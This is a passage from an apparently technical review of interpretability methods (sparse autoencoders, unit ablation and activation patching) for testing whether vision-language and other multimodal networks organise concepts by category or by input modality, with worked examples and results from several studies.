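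The alignment term often increases reconstruction error only slightly. With matching pursuit, it increased the squared error by 16% for the smaller CLIP model but by less than 5% for the other five models. When Lee and colleagues added the same kind of term to a TopK autoencoder for CLIP, the error rose only from 0.090 to 0.091. The group-sparse penalty that Kaushik and colleagues proposed raised it more, to 0.105. This penalty is smaller when one feature is active on both an image and its caption (√2, if both activations are 1) than when a separate feature is active on each (1 + 1 = 2).

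As an alternative, Lee and colleagues propose matching features after training:

1. Train separate autoencoders on images and text.
2. Calculate the correlation between every image feature and every text feature over matching pairs.
3. Pair the features one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
4. Renumber the text features so that each has the same number as its partner.

Renumbering features doesn't change their directions, so it doesn't make reconstruction worse. But it pairs nearly every feature with another, including features whose concept occurs in only one modality. Matching by correlation can also pair different things that occur together, such as a bat in the picture and the word "glove" in the caption.

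They compared the methods on CLIP by using only the sparse codes to find the right caption for an image, and the right class name for an ImageNet photograph:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption (%) | Correct class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| One autoencoder, equal-energy term | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| One autoencoder, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
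| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

The equal-energy term did not help here, although it raised the alignment ratio in every model that Dhimoïla and colleagues tested. The two teams used different types of autoencoder, training data and measures, so this was not a direct replication.

Training separate autoencoders and matching them afterwards worked best for captions, but not for object classes. In the large OpenCLIP model, the separate autoencoders identified 42.4% of classes correctly, against 50.9% for an ordinary single autoencoder and 53.9% for the group-sparse one. Object classes are more relevant than whole captions to the question of category, so preserving separate directions isn't always the better choice.

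An alignment term does not make the dictionary more reproducible either. Dhimoïla and colleagues hoped their assumption would guide autoencoders towards more stable solutions, but in their measurements on CLIP, the average distance between dictionaries from different random seeds was greater with the term. It rose from 0.15 to 0.22 at the smaller dictionary size and from 0.26 to 0.32 at the larger.

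### Changing the picture side only

A penalty applied to only one modality can still change how well features agree across modalities. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained a single dictionary on the image patches and text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which feeds images into a language model. In a standard autoencoder, a feature for a park bench might also be active on the surrounding grass. To prevent this, they grouped neighbouring patches that the model's attention links together. One penalty encouraged each feature to cover a whole group and another encouraged different groups to use different features, but neither applied to text.

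At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the matching region of the image rose from 0.516 to 0.594, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The autoencoder still explained over 99% of the variance. At layer 5, the share of features with consistent meanings in images and text rose by 4.3%. Liao and colleagues suggest that a feature with a cleaner visual meaning is easier to match with its meaning in text.

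The network did not change, so the whole improvement came from the autoencoder. It is small, and it depends on language models that described each feature's pictures and text and then judged whether the descriptions agreed. Still, it suggests another reason why a standard autoencoder may find few shared features. Some features may look inconsistent across modalities because they mix several visual concepts, regardless of the direction any concept has in text.

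### Separating the network from the tool

Whether a dictionary lists "dog" once or twice depends on the autoencoder. How far apart the image and text directions for "dog" are is a property of the network, and a researcher can measure it without an autoencoder:

1. Run a balanced crossed set through the network and centre each modality.
2. Average the embeddings of each concept's photographs, and separately those of its texts.
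3. Calculate the cosine between the two averages.
4. Split the photographs of each concept into two halves and calculate the cosine between their averages, then do the same for the texts. These values show how high the cosine in step 3 could be, given the noise.

If the cosine between photographs and text is close to this limit, the concept has one shared direction, and any split between the two comes from the autoencoder. If the cosine is near zero, an autoencoder that merges them has introduced the sharing. Intermediate values are consistent with both descriptions, and choosing one is a matter of convenience.

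Some differences between networks do seem to survive a change of tool. The table sets the alignment ratio of the standard matching pursuit autoencoder beside the caption results of Lee and colleagues for the four models that both teams studied in this way:

| Model | Alignment ratio | Correct caption, one autoencoder (%) | Correct caption, separate autoencoders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
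| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 18.2 | 22.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 8.9 | 21.0 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 26.5 | 27.4 |

The smaller CLIP has the lowest alignment ratio and the largest relative gain from separate autoencoders. The large OpenCLIP has the highest ratio and gains almost nothing. Both OpenCLIP results would follow if its image and text directions were closer together. The two models in the middle don't fit the pattern, since the one with the higher ratio also has the larger relative gain. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but measuring the cosines between image and text directions could test this explanation.

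To test an aligned autoencoder, a researcher could shuffle the captions before training it. Any shared features that still appear can't reflect a match between particular images and their captions. For the real pairs, the alignment ratio is worth reporting at several dictionary sizes, numbers of active features, penalty strengths and random seeds, to show whether the conclusion depends on a particular setting.

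None of these studies measured directions for whole categories, which can match across modalities much better than directions for single concepts. Suppose each of 25 animals has a component of 0.76 along an animal direction common to both modalities, plus a component of 0.65 that is unique to that animal and modality. The cosine between the image and text directions for each animal is 0.58, so a large dictionary could learn separate image and text features for every animal. But averaging over the 25 animals shrinks the unique components to 0.13, and the cosine between the two averages is 0.97. Such a network would represent the animal category in nearly the same direction for images and text, even though an autoencoder trained on it might find no shared features.

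## Removing units and reading the deficit

Localizers and sparse autoencoders can find units or features that respond to animals, but the network's answers may not depend on them. Ablation tests this directly by silencing the chosen units and measuring what the network can no longer do, much as Warrington and Shallice tested their patients after encephalitis. Unlike with patients, a researcher can choose where the damage goes and undo it, and so can test the same network with thousands of different lesions.

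### The procedure

A crossed experiment with photographs and names of animals and tools could run as follows:

1. Choose animal units with a localizer, using photographs only, and keep other animals and tools for testing.
2. Measure the intact network's accuracy for each category in each modality. The task should require knowledge of the particular concept, such as choosing the right description of a zebra from descriptions of ten animals.
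3. Silence the animal units and measure all four accuracies again.
4. Silence a random group with the same number of units in each layer, and repeat this with many random groups.
5. Do the same with tool units, and with different proportions of each set.

If step 2 tested only whether the network could recognise something as an animal, the network could succeed without identifying which animal it was. For the same reason, Warrington and Shallice's judges gave no credit for naming only the broad class.

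Choosing the units with photographs and testing them on written names makes the result more informative. If silencing them also impairs the network's processing of the written word "zebra", the two modalities depend on some of the same units. But this test requires units in a part of the network that processes both modalities. In Topo-Omni, suppressing face units in the vision encoder couldn't have affected written names, because they don't pass through that encoder.

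Step 5 includes tool units because opposite deficits, like those of J.B.R. and V.E.R., can't both come from animals being harder.

Researchers usually silence a unit by setting its output to zero, which can cause damage unrelated to the information in the unit. Suppose one unit outputs 3 for every photograph, and a second outputs 1 for animals and −1 for tools. The next layer calculates

score = 0.5 × unit 1 + unit 2 − 1.5

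and a positive score means "animal". An animal photograph gets 1.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1 and a tool photograph gets −1. With unit 1 at zero, the scores become −0.5 and −2.5, so the network labels every photograph as a tool. Unit 1 contains no information about category, but silencing it produces what looks like a severe deficit for animals.

Setting unit 1 to its average over photographs would correctly change nothing here. A useful check in a network with a large modality gap is therefore to replace each unit's output with its average for the same modality and see whether the deficit remains. The average should cover equal numbers of animals and tools. Researchers ablate a sparse autoencoder feature by subtracting the feature's activation times its direction from the embedding.

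### Reading the pattern of deficits

Suppose the intact network scores 90% in all four conditions. These invented scores show what different forms of organisation predict:

| Units removed | Animal photographs | Tool photographs | Animal names | Tool names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal units shared by both modalities (category) | 40% | 88% | 40% | 88% |
| Image units shared by both categories (modality) | 40% | 40% | 88% | 88% |
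| Units for animals in photographs only (interaction) | 40% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Units that all inputs depend on | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the third row, only accuracy on animal photographs drops sharply, but the averages are misleading. Animals drop by an average of 26 points and tools by 2, which suggests a category deficit. Photographs also drop by 26 and names by 2, which suggests a modality deficit. The researcher can detect the problem by subtracting the tool deficit from the animal deficit within each modality. The differences are 48 points for photographs and 0 for names in the third row, but 48 for both in the first.

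Removing units may also cause no deficit because the remaining units do the same job. Testing several lesion sizes helps, since a larger lesion may cause a deficit when a small one doesn't.

### Random ablations

Removing random groups of units, each the same size as the group of animal units, shows how much damage comes from losing any group of that size. If none of 999 random removals lowers accuracy for animals as much as removing the animal units does, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

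Each category needs its own baseline, because random damage may not affect all categories equally. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* describes random ablations in three small image classifiers, each with ten classes. In the network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy fell most for the digit 7 and least for the digit 3, although the two were equally well separated in the original data. In the other two networks, which classified Japanese characters and clothing, the classes with more errors before the damage tended to lose more accuracy.

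Suppose removing animal units lowers accuracy by 50 points on animals and 12 on tools, a difference of 38. If removing random units lowers it by 30 and 10, the animal units account for only 20 extra points on animals and 2 on tools. That leaves a difference of 18 points, less than half the original 38. Random removal affects the categories less unequally when they are matched for accuracy in the intact network. The random units should also be about as active as the chosen ones, since silencing a unit that is nearly always at zero has almost no effect.

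### A category deficit without category units

Even a large deficit that passes these checks doesn't prove that the network is organised by category. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, showed this with a network that had no units for categories. They called its organisation "modality-specific", but they meant types of property (visual and functional), not input modality.

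They first estimated how many properties of each type a concept has. These are the averages from the dictionary definitions that their 42 volunteers marked, for the living and nonliving things in one of Warrington and Shallice's experiments:

| | Visual descriptions | Functional descriptions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nonliving things | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 |

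So even nonliving things had more visual than functional descriptions, but the imbalance was much smaller.

The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 were visual and 20 functional, close to the overall 2.9 to 1 ratio in the definitions. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, except that names and pictures had no direct link. A picture could therefore produce a name only through the meaning units.

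Farah and McClelland gave the network ten living and ten nonliving things, each a random pattern of +1 and −1. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and nonliving things used an average of 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. Training adjusted the connections until each picture produced the right meaning and name, and each name produced the right meaning and picture. No unit or connection was reserved for living things.

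They then destroyed visual or functional units at random, damaging a fresh copy of the network five times at each level. An answer counted as correct if the output was closer to the right pattern than to the other 19, so guessing would score 5%. These are the percentages correct, averaged over naming pictures and finding the picture for a name:

| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
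|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| 60% | 70 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 80% | 22 | 80 | 100 | 87 |
| 99% | 5 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

Severe damage to the visual units produced a deficit much like J.B.R.'s, and damage to the functional units produced the reverse. Someone who didn't know how the network worked might conclude that it had separate stores for living and nonliving things.

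The average numbers of visual and functional units per concept explain the category deficits. Without visual units, a living thing keeps on average 2.1 of its 18.2 meaning units (12%), while a nonliving thing keeps 6.7 of 16.1 (42%). Without functional units, living things keep 88% and nonliving things 58%. Lesion size also matters, since destroying 20% of the visual units produced no category deficit.

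The pattern didn't depend on having three times as many visual units. Farah and McClelland found the same two deficits when they repeated the experiment with 40 units of each type. The deficits also appeared after half or twice as much training, and in a version trained without a procedure that spreads learning over many connections. Damage impaired that last version much more, so the size of a deficit depends on training as well as organisation.

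Caramazza and Shelton counted properties differently, which casts doubt on whether the network is a good model of people. But the warning about ablation doesn't depend on their count, because the network shows that a difference in property types is enough to produce a category deficit.

Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen also produced category deficits in a network organised by type of property rather than by category. In their model, widespread as well as localised damage caused the deficits, mainly because the categories differed in how their properties were correlated. Random ablation resembles widespread damage, so a random baseline can itself include a category deficit. This is another reason to calculate the baseline separately for animals and tools.

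### A deficit for names of living things only

The interaction pattern in the deficit table can mislead in the same way. McCarthy and Warrington described a patient who could identify living things from pictures but not from their spoken names, and suggested that the brain might have separate stores for each combination of category and input modality. Farah and McClelland produced a similar deficit by cutting connections from the name units to the visual meaning units, leaving all the meaning units intact. These are the percentages correct:

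| | Living, pictures | Nonliving, pictures | Living, names | Nonliving, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 94 | 98 | 33 | 89 |
| Network, 80% of connections cut | 100 | 100 | 30 | 66 |
| Network, all connections cut | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

With these connections gone, a name can activate the visual units only through the functional units. Nonliving things have enough functional units to recover the rest of their pattern, but living things don't. The network therefore has a deficit for one category in one modality, even though it has no separate store for that category or modality.

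Accuracy on nonliving names was higher when all the connections were gone than when 20% remained. Farah and McClelland attribute this to the surviving connections, which sent noisy activity into the visual units and interfered with recovery. Accuracy therefore needn't fall steadily as a lesion grows.

The patient also failed on the same items from session to session, which some researchers take as a sign of damaged stores rather than damaged access to them. But cutting connections in the network also produced consistent failures, because some concepts depend more than others on particular connections. Warrington and Shallice used the consistency of their own patients' errors to argue for separate visual and verbal stores, and the network result weakens that argument.

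### Testing whether property type explains the deficit

Caramazza and Mahon object that the sensory/functional account predicts that patients with a deficit for living things will lose more visual than functional knowledge, but many of these patients don't.

The patients whom Farah and McClelland review vary:

- Silveri and Gainotti's patient identified animals worse from descriptions of their appearance than from other descriptions, but still recognised only 58% from the others, which healthy people found easy.
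- A patient of Basso and colleagues scored no better than chance on visual questions but answered 35 of 42 functional questions correctly. Most of the questions, though not all, were about living things.
- One of Farah's own patients was outside the normal range only for visual knowledge of living things. His nonvisual knowledge was also worse for living than for nonliving things, by a wider margin than in any of 12 healthy people.
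- Another of her patients was at chance on both visual and nonvisual properties of living things, but far above chance on nonvisual properties of nonliving things.

The first three fit the prediction of a larger visual loss, though functional knowledge was often impaired too. The fourth seems to support Caramazza and Mahon, but scores at chance can't fall further, so a difference between the two types of knowledge could have gone undetected.

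In Farah and McClelland's network, visual damage can also impair functional knowledge because the meaning units support one another. When most of a concept's units are gone, the rest don't get enough input to reach their correct values. With 99% of the visual units removed, the functional units' match to their correct pattern was 0.65 for living things and 0.81 for nonliving things, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1. A loss of functional knowledge about animals therefore doesn't rule out the property-type explanation, though a functional loss as large as the visual one would be much harder to explain this way.

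The same experiment suggests another test, which is to check the meaning units as well as naming accuracy. Over all the meaning units, visual and functional together, the match fell to 0.32 for living things and 0.42 for nonliving things. The functional units for nonliving things still scored 0.81, so their visual units must have been below 0.42. Visual knowledge of nonliving things was badly damaged too, yet the network still matched 73% of them with their names or pictures, because a few surviving properties were enough to pick out the right item from 20.

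A researcher who finds an animal deficit after ablation can therefore ask about properties of both types for both categories. The two explanations predict different losses:

| Property tested | Loss if the units represent animals | Loss if the units represent visual properties |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, animals ("has stripes") | large | large |
| Functional, animals ("gives milk") | large | smaller |
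| Visual, tools ("has a serrated edge") | little | large |
| Functional, tools ("is for cutting wood") | little | little or moderate |

Visual properties of tools are the most useful of the four, because the explanations' predictions differ most for them. The questions should be about equally hard for the intact network. They should also include both true and false properties, because if every property were true, a damaged network that always answers "yes" would get every question right.

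Names are better than photographs for this test. A photograph of a zebra shows its stripes, so the network could answer correctly without using anything it had learned about zebras. With photographs, the questions would have to be about visual properties the picture doesn't show, such as an animal's colour in a greyscale image.

Violins, elbows and rubies are useful test cases here too. If the ablation removed visual properties, the network should get worse at rubies as well as animals, but not if it removed the animal category. The test should be repeated in each modality, because units might represent visual properties for photographs and something else for words.

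### Silencing units in a self-supervised network

Farah and McClelland decided in advance what each unit would represent. In most modern networks, researchers have to infer this from the units' responses. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet without category labels, then ablated units in it. The training method, Barlow Twins, rewards the network for giving similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same photograph and for making the embedding's dimensions as independent as possible.

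They used the same kind of localizer as Dipani and Ratan Murty, but set the threshold by correcting for the number of tests. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. The figure was 14.6% in an untrained copy of the network, where the preferences were weaker and didn't carry over to new images.

Because the network had never learned any labels, Prince and colleagues trained a linear readout to assign photographs to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They penalised large weights so that each class would rely on few units. The correct class was among the readout's five highest-scoring classes for 61.5% of photographs. They then set all the face-selective units to zero in seven layers at once, measured how the readout's performance changed for every class, and repeated this for body, scene and word units. They didn't retrain the readout afterwards,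 so the experiment tested whether the existing readout depended on the zeroed units. Retraining would have tested whether the remaining units still contained the information.

| Units silenced | Classes with the largest losses |
|---|---|
| Faces | dog breeds, and objects often pictured with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
| Bodies | animals and clothing |
| Scenes | places and large objects |
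| Written words | insects, and objects such as padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

Silencing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points in the ten classes it hurt most. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy in those ten classes by 2.4 points. Across all 1,000 classes, the losses from face and scene lesions correlated at −0.21, and the average correlation between pairs of lesions was only 0.02, so the lesions affected largely different classes.

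Using the same images to pick the ten worst classes out of 1,000 and to measure their losses would exaggerate the damage, because some classes do badly by chance. Prince and colleagues therefore chose the ten classes with half of the test images and measured their losses on the other half. Each class had only 25 images in each half, so a single changed answer moved its score by 4 percentage points. A class chosen because of a few unlucky images would tend to show a smaller loss in the second half. A crossed experiment needs the same precaution if the researcher looks for the most impaired concepts after an ablation.

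Removing random groups with the same number of units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between classes. This result differs from that of the random ablations in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, perhaps because those networks were much smaller and lost units from one layer at a time. The lack of differences also means that the dog breeds weren't affected most just because they are hard to tell apart, since random damage would then have affected them most too.

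Classes that activated a group of units more strongly before the damage tended to lose more accuracy afterwards. The average correlation between activation and the change in accuracy was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between classes. Activation is therefore a useful guide to a unit's importance but a poor substitute for ablation. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* likewise concludes that neither strong nor selective responses are enough to establish that a unit is important.

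Prince and colleagues conclude that the selective units have distinct functional roles, and the random ablations support this. It is less clear that those roles match the categories the units are named after. The largest losses after silencing word units included insects, so a researcher who saw only the deficit might have labelled them insect units. Prince and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the scarcity of writing in ImageNet, or that thin-lined objects such as insects might help a visual system learn letters. If the units do respond to thin lines, the insect deficit is the same kind of result as Farah and McClelland's, in which losing a visual property looks like losing a category.

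The network takes only images, and its written words are pictures of text, so the experiment fills only the photograph half of the deficit table. A researcher could fill the other half by silencing units in the shared layers of a vision-language model and measuring the deficits for names as well.

### Which architecture produces shared concepts?

Silencing shared units can impair performance on photographs and names together only if the network has such units. In *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph compared seven small networks to find out which arrangement best combines what different modalities have in common. All seven had 60 hidden units and the same number of connections, and differed only in how those connections were arranged.

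The networks learned 16 concepts, each with 12 features in each of three modalities, such as words, images and actions. Each modality's features grouped the concepts differently, and another grouping appeared only when the features from all three were combined. Given a concept in one modality, the network had to produce the concept's features in all three. In a second round, a control signal specified which modality was relevant, and the network had to produce only the features in that modality.

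All the networks trained to the same standard of accuracy, so Jackson and colleagues compared their internal representations. They correlated the similarities between concepts in each hidden layer with the similarities over all 36 features, and took the best layer's correlation as the network's score. These are the approximate changes in that score for each change of design, taken from the middle of the confidence intervals:

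| Change of design | No control signal | With control signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs joining pairs of modalities, in place of direct links | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| One hub for all three modalities, in place of paired hubs | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| Moving the single hub to a deeper layer | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Adding a few shortcuts to the deep hub | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| Adding paired hubs below the deep hub (no shortcuts) | −0.18 | −0.37 |

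The best network had a single deep hub shared by all modalities, with sparse shortcuts from the layers specific to each modality. The score was about 0.3 lower when the control signal acted directly on the hub than when it acted on the earlier layers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that depth protects the hub from the demands of the current task.

The network with only direct links learned fastest but represented the shared structure worst. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate before any damage yet organise their concepts differently.

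Other trained multimodal networks may not develop such a hub. The researchers designed the concepts so that the most important structure was spread across modalities, and a network scores higher if it collects that structure in one layer. A network that kept part of the structure in each of several layers would score lower even if it used all of it. The simulations are also tiny compared with a vision-language model. Still, they suggest that the deeper layers shared by all modalities are the place to look for units that affect all of them. Removing units near an input should mainly impair that input's modality, while removing a random part of the hub should impair all modalities.

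Jackson and colleagues also compared two kinds of damage to the best network. They removed connections to, from and within the hub to imitate semantic dementia, in which patients gradually lose knowledge of concepts. They added noise to the control signal to imitate semantic aphasia, in which patients have trouble using their knowledge as a task requires. They set the amount of each kind of damage so that both caused the same total number of errors.

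Hub damage more often produced wrong features in the modality the task called for, while control damage more often activated features from irrelevant modalities. Patients' errors differ in a similar way. Someone with semantic dementia may call a zebra a "horse", while someone with semantic aphasia may call a squirrel an "acorn".

Ablation studies of category and modality should record the wrong answers as well as the accuracy, because an accuracy score counts all wrong answers the same. If a network whose animal units have been removed labels a photograph of a dog "horse", it has lost the particular animal but not the category. If it answers "hammer" as often as "horse", it has lost the category too.

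## Swapping activations between modalities

Ablation can show that a network needs the same units for photographs and words, but not that those units represent an animal in the same way in both. To test this with activation patching, a researcher saves the activation that represents "dog" while the network processes the word, inserts it while the network processes a photograph of a hammer, and checks whether the network then answers as if the photograph showed a dog.

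### The procedure

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a text example. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves one component's activation and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. A cross-modal version could run as follows:

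1. Give the network the word "dog" with the question "Is this alive?" and save its activations at one layer.
2. Give it a photograph of a hammer with the same question and record how strongly it favours "yes" over "no".
3. Repeat step 2 with the saved activation inserted at the same layer.
4. Measure the answer to an ordinary photograph of a dog, to see how large a complete change would be.

The question shouldn't ask for the object's name, because an activation containing the word "dog" could make the network produce that word without affecting what it recognises.

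The usual measure is the difference between the logits, the network's scores, for the two answers. Suppose "yes" minus "no" is −4 for the hammer, 4 for the dog and 2 for the patched hammer. The patch has then produced (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 75% of the full change. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, but adds heavy noise to all the image tokens and then restores one component at a time.

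### What to insert

Cases A and B show that a successful swap can have different meanings. Suppose the later layers answer "animal" whenever units 2 and 3 add up to more than zero. This rule classifies every photograph and word correctly in both cases. The photograph of the hammer starts at (3, −1, 0), and three interventions change it as follows:

| Intervention on the hammer photograph | Case A | Case B |
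|---|---|---|
| Replace it with the word "dog" | (−3, 1, 0): animal | (−3, 0, 1): animal |
| Add the difference between the words "dog" and "hammer" | (3, 1, 0): animal | (3, −1, 2): animal |
| Find the direction that separates the words, and copy the dog photograph's value along it | (3, 1, 0): animal | (3, −1, 0): tool |

Inserting activity from a word works even in Case B, where the network encodes category along different directions for photographs and words. Success therefore shows only that the later layers can use a word's code at an image position. Only copying one photograph's value into another, along a direction learned from words, separates the two cases, because it tests whether the network also uses that direction for photographs.

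### Choosing the layer and position

A photograph's tokens don't correspond to a word's. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) changes the activations at every position at once because visual information is spread over hundreds of tokens. Another option is to swap activations at the last token before the answer, which is the same for both modalities.

Ogata and Nakashima's noise experiment suggests that swapping the activations of Gemma 4 12B's image tokens at layer 30 would probably fail however the network organised concepts, because the answer no longer depends on those tokens. The last token can still affect the answer at that layer.

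The method of inserting activations also has to suit the network's design. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL process image and text tokens in the same sequence, while Llama-3.2-Vision brings in images through separate attention layers.

### Controls

If the network has a shared code for category, different insertions into the hammer photograph should have these effects on "Is this alive?":

| Inserted activation | Expected answer |
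|---|---|
| From the word "dog" or "horse" | yes |
| From a photograph of a dog (same-modality swap) | yes |
| From the word "saw" (wrong concept) | no |
| A random direction of the same length | no |

The same-modality swap shows how well patching can work at that layer and position. If this swap fails, a failed swap from text isn't evidence of separate codes. Swapping in activations from the word "saw" tests whether the answer depends on the category rather than on the mere presence of text activity. Repeating all the swaps with the question "Is this a tool?" helps because a damaged network might answer "yes" to anything.

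### Inserting words into images and sounds

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* proposes that language models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in their middle layers, whatever the modality. LLaVA and Chameleon represented images closer to their own captions than to other captions, although neither model's training directly rewards this.

To test whether Chameleon uses this shared space, the researchers showed it images with two colours and replaced the activations for one colour with a direction calculated from colour words. They then asked it to name both colours. At the best layers, over 80% of the answers gave both the new colour and the unchanged one. A general bias towards the inserted word would have affected both colours.

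The experiment closest to object categories used SALMONN, a model that takes sound and text. The researchers played it 1,000 animal sounds and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they subtracted the output embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to score a word) of the animal's name from the activations and added the embedding of another animal's name. Replacing mammals with non-mammals made "yes" less likely, and the reverse made it more likely. The effect grew with the strength of the intervention.

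This is good evidence that information from words can affect a judgement about sounds, and the answer wasn't the inserted word itself. But the vector came from words, so the result would be the same in Case B. Replacing one mammal with another would be a useful control, since the answer should stay "yes". The question also distinguishes some animals from others, rather than animals from tools.

### Separate circuits for the same task

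In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict the idea of a hub. They gave Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3 five tasks, each in matching image and text versions: counting objects, arithmetic, finding an object's colour from its position, recalling facts about people or landmarks, and judging sentiment.

For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that produces most of the model's behaviour. The components were single units and attention heads, which move information between tokens. To test a circuit, they kept its activations and replaced all others with those from a prompt with a different answer. They used the smallest circuit that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.

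They then measured how many components the image and text circuits shared, on a scale where 0% is the overlap between random circuits and 100% means the circuits are identical. They also swapped parts of the two circuits, exchanging the choice of components but not their activations.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of exchanging that part |
|---|---|---|
| The image or its text equivalent | about 0% | as bad as using random components |
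| The question | 12% | little |
| The last token before the answer | 38% | little |

From the question onward, the model therefore uses different components for images and text, but they perform much the same function. Its processing of the image or text that the question is about is specific to each modality.

Image tokens became more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers, but by then the model had already moved much of their information to later positions. To test whether this delay hurts performance, Nikankin and colleagues copied image activations from later layers back into earlier ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between image and text tasks. Doing the same with text usually helped less, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. However, they chose the best of many pairs of layers, which may exaggerate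 the improvement if they used the same prompts to choose and to test.

### Whether different layers explain the conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because Nikankin and colleagues compare components, while *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* compares the embeddings those components produce. Separate sets of units can write to the same direction, so separate circuits don't rule out a shared representation.

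Depth explains some of the rest. Both studies find more agreement after the first layers, but in different layers, and they use different models and measures. Nikankin and colleagues measure each image token's highest similarity to any text token. Unlike *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, they don't subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs, so part of the increase they find could come from all tokens becoming more alike.

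The evidence conflicts on whether a model normally uses the shared space while processing an image. The colour and sound experiments show that models can use inserted word information. The gain from copying late activations back suggests that image representations ordinarily become text-like too late to be fully useful. Rajaram and colleagues failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT with class names, which is further evidence against a space that the two modalities fully share.

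### Number representations across modality and operation

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, directly tested whether two modalities use the same directions. They gave Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems, each as text and as an image of the written expression, so the same number, such as 52, could be the answer in all four conditions. They used only problems the model solved in both modalities.

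They worked at layer 43 of 48, on the last token before the answer. For each condition, they trained 22 directions so that swapping two problems' values along those directions would swap their answers. The swap produced the complete intended number in 69% to 86% of cases.

They then used directions learned from text to swap activations between two images, and vice versa, like the last intervention in the Case A and B table. They scored the results by

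recovery = (borrowed − random) ÷ (own − random)

where each term is the success rate with that set of directions. With rates of 40% for borrowed, 75% for own and 5% for random directions, recovery would be 35 ÷ 70 = 50%.

Recovery averaged 77.3% when only the operation changed and 53.2% when only the modality changed. Across all cross-modal pairs, directions learned from images recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, while those learned from text recovered 33.4% in images. The two modalities therefore share some, but far from all, of their directions.

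In the next experiment, Juan and colleagues took the change between two numbers in one modality, transformed it and inserted it along the other modality's own directions. They fitted each transformation on some problems and tested it on others:

| Transformation | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Scaling only | 0.6% |
| Rotation only | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear transformation | 96.3% |

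A change from 52 to 71 thus relates to other changes in nearly the same way in both modalities, but its orientation and size differ. Changes in images were about 0.65 times as large as in text. The 53.2% is better evidence that the directions differ than the fact that scaling alone failed. Training gives each set of 22 directions an arbitrary orientation, so their coordinates wouldn't match even if the two sets covered the same space.

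### How a shared output vocabulary misleads

Juan and colleagues argue that similarity measures can't settle such questions, partly because representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment ignore rotation. This isn't a problem for distances measured directly between photographs and words.

Their other objection also applies to those distances. Just before the answer, the model is preparing to output a digit in all four conditions. Its activations may be similar because the next output is the same, even if it has no shared representation of number.

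To test this, they divided each set of 22 directions into nine that affect the scores of the ten digits and 13 that have no direct effect on them. Removing the nine digit directions cut the success rate of swaps to below 1%, while removing nine random directions left it between 34% and 79%. But the other 13 directions still contained information about the number. After alignment, a number absent from the fitting could be identified from them, out of 20 candidates, in 75.5% of cases, compared with 38.3% for random directions that also avoided the digit scores.

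These 13 directions mainly affected the next digit. In one example, the researchers took the digit directions from a problem with the answer 52 and the 13 directions from one with the answer 57. The model still began with 5, but in 77.6% of such tests its top prediction for the second digit came from the number that supplied the 13 directions. Juan and colleagues conclude that the model forms an abstract number and produces it digit by digit. A plan for the second digit alone could cause the same change, so the result rules out an effect of the current digit more clearly than an effect of output in general. The researchers found the same overall pattern in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

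### What carries over to object categories

If a network is about to answer "animal" to both a photograph and a word, its late activations may match only because the answer is the same. A researcher could ask the network to answer "A" or "B" instead, and vary which letter means "animal" and which means "tool". A direction that represents the category should then stay the same when the letter changes.

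The rotation test needs more care, because a rotation can turn any one direction into any other and so could always align a single contrast between animals and tools. Numbers make a stricter test because there are many of them, and their relations to one another have to match too. With objects, the researcher would have to fit the rotation on some concepts and test it on others. The modalities may also share a different amount for objects than for numbers, since numbers have an exact order and the images here contained written expressions, not photographs.

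### Steering objects in Gemma 3

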